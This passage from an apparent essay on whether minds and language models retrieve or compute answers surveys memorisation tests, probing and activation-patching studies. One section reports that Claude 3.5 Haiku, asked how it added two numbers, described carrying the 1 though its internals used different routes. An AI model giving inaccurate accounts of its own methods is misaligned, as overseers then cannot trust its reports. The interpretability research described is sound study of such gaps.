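Burge's account explains why Maya's belief may still be justified, but the belief no longer depends on her premises as it once did. Suppose her proof relied on a lemma, a smaller result proved earlier, and she now learns that the lemma is false. If she remembered the proof, she would give up the theorem or look for another proof. Since she has forgotten it, she won't see the connection and will keep believing the theorem. Harman used this kind of forgetting to explain why people often keep beliefs after learning that the original evidence was worthless. In this respect, Maya is like a program that returns a stored answer after someone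 has corrected the rule that produced it.

Maya might also remember that she once proved the theorem, without remembering how. She could then reason that she was careful at school, so the theorem is probably true. That would be a new inference, but its premises would be about her rather than about odd numbers.

Suppose that Tom memorised the same theorem from a book and has since forgotten the book. He gives the same answer as Maya, just as quickly, so a psychologist timing their answers couldn't tell them apart. At most, Tom inferred the theorem from the fact that a trustworthy book said so, not from anything about odd numbers.

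Burge thinks even Tom's belief can draw on the author's proof, as Maya's draws on her own. He holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have reason not to, and that another person's words can pass on a justification much as memory preserves one. Critics object that Tom had to see the page and rely on someone else's honesty and competence, so his justification depends on experience in a way Maya's doesn't.

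Even if Burge is right about Tom, only Maya's belief came from her own reasoning about odd numbers. If the theorem had been false and its proof had contained a gap, Maya would have been responsible for missing the gap, while Tom could have blamed the author.

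## Retrieval and computation in language models

Timing couldn't distinguish Maya from Tom, and it is even less useful for a language model. A language model is a program that extends a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes each prediction from the text so far and a set of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The weights could hold stored answers, because training can fit them to particular questions, and they could also hold procedures, because they determine what operations the program carries out on any text.

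A standard model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the token completes a famous date or a difficult sum, so researchers can't use delay to tell retrieval from calculation. But they can ask a model thousands of slightly different questions without one affecting the next, and they can read and change the numbers inside it while it works, neither of which is possible with a child.

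### Edited numbers, new wording and new rules

Suppose a model saw this question in training: "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 9. How many are left?" If it answers 15, it may be recalling a stored answer. A tester can change 24 to 31, which makes 22 the right answer. If the model still answers 15, it has probably retrieved the old answer. An answer of 22 rules that out, but the edited question might also have been in the training text, and the answer alone doesn't show whether the model went through any steps.

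A paraphrase changes a question's wording but keeps its numbers, as in "After selling 9 of her 24 rolls, how many does a baker have left?" A model that answers correctly isn't relying on a store of answers that works only for the exact wording, but it could still be retrieving the answer to the most similar stored question. That method would do badly on edited numbers, because a question about 31 rolls is similar enough to one about 24 to get the same answer. Testers therefore learn more by making both changes.

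Testers can also train a model on problems that follow some rules and test it on problems that follow different ones. A model that succeeds can't have stored the answers, or even the rules. To be sure, the testers have to know everything the model saw in training, which is easiest with a small model they train themselves. Even then, a model may be able to work out an unfamiliar rule but unable to apply it several times in a row.

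### School problems in eleven languages

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models edited and paraphrased versions of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. The models, which have 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, normally write out their reasoning before they answer.

The researchers first asked how much of the written reasoning the models needed. They cut the text off at various points and made the model answer at once. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model got about 20 per cent of the problems right at the first attempt with no written reasoning at all. To measure this ability, Liu and colleagues used the score

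LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r)(1 − g(r)) dr,

where *r* is the fraction of the reasoning that the model can see, *a(r)* is the share of problems it then gets right, and *g(r)* is the share of those right answers that already appear in the visible text. If the model gets 60 per cent right halfway through, and a quarter of those answers are already on the page, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. In English, the largest model scored 0.53 on the school problems but only 0.06 on problems from an American mathematics competition.

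A model could score highly without written steps by recalling memorised answers or by computing them. Liu and colleagues therefore took the school problems that a model had got right without written steps at least once in ten attempts, and made two new versions, one with a single number changed and one with the question reworded. The table shows the largest model's results with and without written steps, again allowing ten attempts.

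| Language | Old answer after a number changed, no steps | Same, with steps | Right answer after rewording, no steps | Same, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

About 10 per cent of the edits left the right answer unchanged, so the first two columns overstate memorisation somewhat. The rewording results probably understate how well the models coped, because a model that got a question right once in ten attempts might fail on the next ten even with the same wording.

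Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorise some answers but mostly work them out again. The test with edited numbers supports only part of this, because the researchers counted how often a model repeated the old answer, not how often it found the new one. A model that guessed 40 for the baker with 31 rolls would count as having noticed the change. The results support the conclusion that most answers depended on the numbers in the question and not on its exact wording, but it is harder to say how much calculation went into them. The effect of writing out steps is clearer, since doing so made the models repeat the old answer less often in every language the researchers tested.

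### A row of cells with a hidden rule

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) describes a test with new rules for a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change at once. The main experiments use 20 cells, and each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of the two cells on each side. These five cells can form 32 patterns, so a rule is a lookup table with 32 entries, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

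A model sees ten successive rows of cells and has to predict a later one without being told the rule. To predict the next row, it has to infer the rule's table from the ten rows and apply it to each cell. To predict the row after that, it has to apply the table to a row it hasn't seen, which requires composition. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 950,000 examples and tested them on 100,000 others, none of which used a rule from the training set.

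Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a series of stages called layers. A transformer with four layers predicted all 20 cells of the next row correctly 95 per cent of the time. Retrieving a similar rule from training wouldn't explain this accuracy. By a rough count, the nearest of 950,000 random rules would usually differ from a new one in three or four of its 32 entries. If every pattern were equally common, a model that used the nearest rule would get the whole row right no more than about one time in seven.

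When the same kind of model had to predict two rows ahead, its accuracy fell to 40 per cent, and for three or four rows it was below 25 per cent. It could find an unfamiliar rule but usually couldn't apply it twice. Adding layers, up to about twelve, improved predictions three rows ahead, but predictions four rows ahead stayed poor even with sixteen layers. Making each layer wider hardly helped.

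Training the model to write out the intermediate rows made a much larger difference, and it got more than 90 per cent right even four rows ahead. Each row it writes becomes part of its input, so it can apply the rule once, then apply it again to the result. Another model learned to predict three rows ahead without being shown the intermediate rows. Its training rewarded accurate final rows and let it write any text before giving them.

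*Beyond Memorization* also tests existing language models on an equivalent puzzle in words, about friends around a table who raise or lower their hands. With seven friends and a rule involving only immediate neighbours, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next round 72 per cent of the time and the round four steps ahead 69 per cent. Several other models did about as well as always repeating the last round would. No model reached 10 per cent on a version with twenty friends and a rule involving more distant neighbours. These were 2025 models, and newer ones are considerably stronger. The simple version is a weaker test of memorisation, because it has only 256 possible rules and nobody kept them out of the models' training text.

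### A proof that nobody had written

No training text can contain the answer to an open mathematical problem. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can't stay sharply focused for long. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models produced their proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a computer-checked version in Lean was ready the next day.

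The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, mathematicians had previously proved it only in up to three dimensions.

A year earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports, the model had actually found published solutions that the person who runs a website about these problems didn't know about. This was useful, but it was retrieval, whereas local smoothing in every dimension had no finished proof to retrieve.

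The models may still have recalled individual steps. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* says that groups of experts will make sure the write-ups credit the techniques and ideas the models drew on. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician says of an earlier proof that she and others recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the AI hadn't credited. But even a proof made entirely of remembered techniques has to combine them in a way nobody had before. A child similarly combines remembered sums of single digits to add 4,785 and 2,968.

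### Steps that come from memory

A model can also make mistakes in its written steps because it recalls something familiar. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, studied OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public. In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. It wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the researchers think this led to the mistake.

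To test this more generally, they took the 20 tokens the model rated most probable at a given point and checked whether the more probable ones were also those that most often follow the immediately preceding words in the training text. They did the same for words in the question and for earlier parts of the answer. The immediately preceding words gave the strongest match for up to 67 per cent of wrong tokens.

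A match of this kind doesn't prove that the phrase caused the mistake, since a common continuation may also be probable for other reasons. Li and colleagues also made the questions less familiar, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82 to 25.6 per cent. But they did this by using longer numbers, decimals and base two, which probably also make the calculation harder. A person who works out every answer would probably make more mistakes on these questions too.

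Writing out steps can also make a model less accurate when it could recall the answer directly. OLMo 2 capitalised 87.5 per cent of book titles correctly when it answered directly, but 26.7 per cent when it wrote out steps. Li and colleagues suggest that it could retrieve well-known titles whole, while each extra step gave it another chance to make a mistake.

### Reading a value and replacing it

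Suppose someone adds 28 and 37 on paper and writes a small 1 above the tens column. An observer who sees the 1 can't tell whether the person used it or wrote it out of habit and then ignored it. If the observer secretly changes it to a 2 and the answer becomes 75 instead of 65, the person must have used it.

Researchers can read intermediate values in a language model and test whether the model uses them. At every layer of a transformer, each token has a state, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates using the states of earlier tokens. Researchers usually read an intermediate value by training a probe, a simple program that learns to predict the value from the state. They test whether the model uses the value by replacing all or part of the state with the corresponding part from the model's run on another question, then checking whether the answer changes as expected. This applies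 the idea behind Evans's causal test, except that researchers make the change themselves instead of relying on an injury.

Much of the early work concerned sums. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. They showed it about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it learned only those, as if it were filling in an answer table, but much later in training it began to get the others right too. The researchers found that it now represented numbers as angles, like positions of a clock hand, and combined them with identities from trigonometry such as

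cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Children seem to start by counting and later remember some of the answers, but this network went from memorising to calculating.

A general language model may do arithmetic by combining many small heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than by using a table of sums or the method taught in school. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found language models doing this. One part of the network might respond when the answer should fall within a certain range and make all the numbers in that range slightly more probable. Another might do the same for answers with a certain remainder. No single part determines the answer, but more parts raise the probability of the right number than of any other.

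### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports similar experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models. The researchers diagrammed how parts of the model seemed to influence one another, then tested the diagrams by changing those parts.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" without writing "Texas". The researchers found a representation of Texas inside the model, and when they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas to find the capital, as the reader of the printed dictionary used "dog" to get from "puppy" to "animal". Each link, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, may be a stored fact, but the second lookup depends on the result of the first. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas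 to Austin, so the model may retrieve and compute the same answer at the same time.

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The memorised fact works like an entry in a step table, since it also applies to 16 + 29 and 86 + 9. Both routes produce intermediate results, so the model computes the sum, but not by carrying.

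When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Adults may also misreport their method, saying they remembered a sum when they counted too quickly to notice. A model's explanation of its method is therefore no more reliable than theirs.

### When a readable value is only a copy

Many studies rely on reading values from a model's state without replacing them. Researchers often conclude that a model has added two numbers if a probe can find the sum in its state, and that it hasn't if the probe fails. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, argues that neither conclusion is reliable.

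Merin began with a value that needs no calculation, a digit in the question. He made ten copies of each maths question that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between the model's states at the end of the question must come from that digit. A probe that compared the ten copies identified the digit 79 to 88 per cent of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth. Guessing would give 10 per cent. A standard probe, which uses one question at a time, was right only 12 to 27 per cent of the time. Even after training on about 45,000 questions, the best standard probe reached only 52 per cent. A probe's failure to find a value is therefore weak evidence that the value is missing.

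Successful probes can mislead too. An irrelevant number elsewhere in the question also left a trace at the end, as did the name of a colour. If the state contains copies of 3 and 4, a probe trained to find their sum may be able to work out something about the 7 by doing some of the adding itself. Merin therefore measures how well the same probe does given only the original digits, and counts only what it can read from the model beyond that.

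A probe may be able to read a sum from a network that has not added. The network may instead combine 3 and 4 into an arbitrary mixture that differs for each pair of digits. A probe could learn which mixture belongs to which pair, and so read off their sum, their difference or any other function of them. To detect this, Merin changes the operation. If a model really adds when a child receives stickers, it should subtract when the same child loses them, so the sum should stand out in the first problem and the difference in the second.

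Merin tried this on Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times. The repetition is meant to work like unwritten reasoning. A typical problem starts with 30 stickers, adds 30 and takes away 13, and the model answers 47 without writing 60. Merin looked at the model's state partway through its answer and removed the variation that copies of the numbers and the answer's last digit could explain. The table shows how much of the remaining variation the sum and the difference of the first two numbers explained.

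| Problem | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The child receives stickers | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| The child loses stickers | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In each case, the value that the problem needs explains more than the other. To measure this, Merin averages the two leads and divides by the average share for the needed value:

((0.6 − 0.4) + (0.8 − 0.1)) / (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.64.

His unrounded data give 0.63. Simulated networks that only copied and mixed their inputs never reached 0.30, the threshold he had set, so the model's state seems to follow the operation. But the effect is small. By this point the model has also nearly finished its answer, and 47 plus the 13 stickers from the question is also 60, so the 60 could be either a step towards the answer or a combination of the answer with a copied number. Replacing the part of the state that represented the 60 changed the next digit in only about 4 per cent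 of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random part. Merin leaves open whether the model uses it.

### Where the model uses a value

Merin's version of the Dallas question gives a clearer result. He asked another model, Qwen2.5-7B, for the capital of a given city's country. At the last token of the city's name, he replaced the part of the model's internal state that represented the country with the part for another country. The answer changed to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs. Replacing a random part, or the part that represented only the city's name, had no effect.

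At the end of the same questions, a probe could identify the country 92 to 100 per cent of the time from the twelfth layer on. But replacing the country there had no effect, and up to the twentieth layer, replacing the entire state had no effect either. The probe could easily read the country at a position where the model didn't use it.

Merin used the same approach to test Kudo and colleagues' (2026) conclusion that models work out sub-answers only while writing their reasoning. In their problems, the model might be given *b* = 3 + 2 and *a* = 2 + *b* and have to find *a*. When Qwen2.5-7B answered without writing *b*, a probe at the end of the question could identify *b* up to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common value. The model seemed to have already worked out the sub-answer.

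To test whether a model works out an intermediate value and carries it forward, Merin paired questions that have the same answer but reach it differently. For example, *a* is 7 both when *b* is 5 and *a* = 2 + *b*, and when *b* = 2 + 2 and *a* = 3 + *b*. If the model carries forward the value of *b*, replacing the first question's 5 with the second question's 4 should make it answer 2 + 4, or 6, which is wrong for both questions. Merin replaced the entire states of all five tokens between the equation for *b* and the last token before the answer, at every layer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. Replacing the state of the original number that differed between the questions produced it in 88 to 90 per cent.

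This is good evidence that the model didn't carry *b* forward separately through those five tokens. In pairs of questions with different answers, replacing the same tokens gave the other question's answer about 8 per cent of the time, so the model may have carried something weaker, such as an early version of the final answer. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer.

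The model seems to return to the original numbers around layer 23 of 28 and produce the answer soon afterwards. It may calculate *b* at that point, but Merin notes that a memorised table of answers for each combination of the three digits would also fit the results. There are at most 1,000 combinations for each choice of plus and minus signs, so a model could store such a table. Larger numbers would make that explanation less plausible.

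Merin also checked his tests on cases where he already knew the answer. The first version of his test that changes the operation failed because it didn't detect a computed value just before the model wrote it down. The revised version passed two new checks, but in small networks it also gave positive results in places where nothing used the value. It can help show that a value is present, but showing that the model uses it requires replacing the value. If the replacement has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the value, unless replacing an equally faint value in the same way does have an effect when the model is known to use it.

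### Memorised answers that pass through the right ones

The experiments so far test whether a model retrieves an answer or computes it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found small networks in which the two depend on each other. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5 per cent of them. For 3012 + 2473, for example, it had to learn 7143 instead of 5485. No rule of addition produces 7143, so the network had to memorise it.

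Early in training, the network gave the right answers even to addition questions that were paired with wrong answers in its training data, although it had never seen the right answers to those questions. It learned the wrong answers only later, and it continued to add other numbers correctly. At the second layer, the researchers could still read the correct first digit in about half of the memorised cases. By the last layer, the wrong digit had almost always replaced it.

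Merin's work shows that a digit someone can read may play no part in the answer, but Du and colleagues also changed what was inside a network. They trained another transformer on invented relationships between people. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", it had to find that Drew is Adam's mentor and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. Again, some of the training answers were wrong. The network could in principle have linked those questions directly to their wrong answers, without using information about the person in the middle. But when the researchers removed that information, the network became worse at giving the wrong answers it had memorised too.

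The network partly used the intermediate results of a correct calculation to find a stored wrong answer, so it seems that it didn't keep its memorised answers in a separate table. Similarly, Hellman's attacker may have to do several operations to reach a key that was already in the table. These were very small networks trained on deliberately corrupted data, so large language models may store ordinary facts differently. Still, evidence that a model computes the right intermediate result doesn't guarantee that it also computes its final answer.

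### One direction for reasoning

Some researchers hoped for a simpler way to tell reasoning from recall. A state with 1,024 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Any direction in that space gives each state a score, based on how far the point lies along that direction. In 2025, Hong and colleagues reported that one direction separates questions that call for reasoning from those that call for memory. A later training method used such a direction and kept it fixed as training changed the model.

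Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions. A single direction separated the two kinds with 99.75 per cent accuracy, matching a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. After the model received further training on maths, with rewards for good answers, a single direction still separated them almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged only 0.45 across the layers. A direction that researchers find before further training can therefore be a poor guide afterwards.

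It is also doubtful that the direction measures reasoning at either stage. A program that looked only at which words appeared in the questions sorted them with 96 per cent accuracy, so the direction may mostly separate maths from general knowledge. Nabi didn't test whether changing the model's state along the direction would change its answers. The labels "reasoning" and "recall" describe the questions, not how the model answered them, and Nwadike and colleagues point out that different models can answer the same question in different ways. If Qwen3-0.6B had memorised the answer to a maths problem, its state would probably still fall on the "reasoning" side, because the question would still be about maths.
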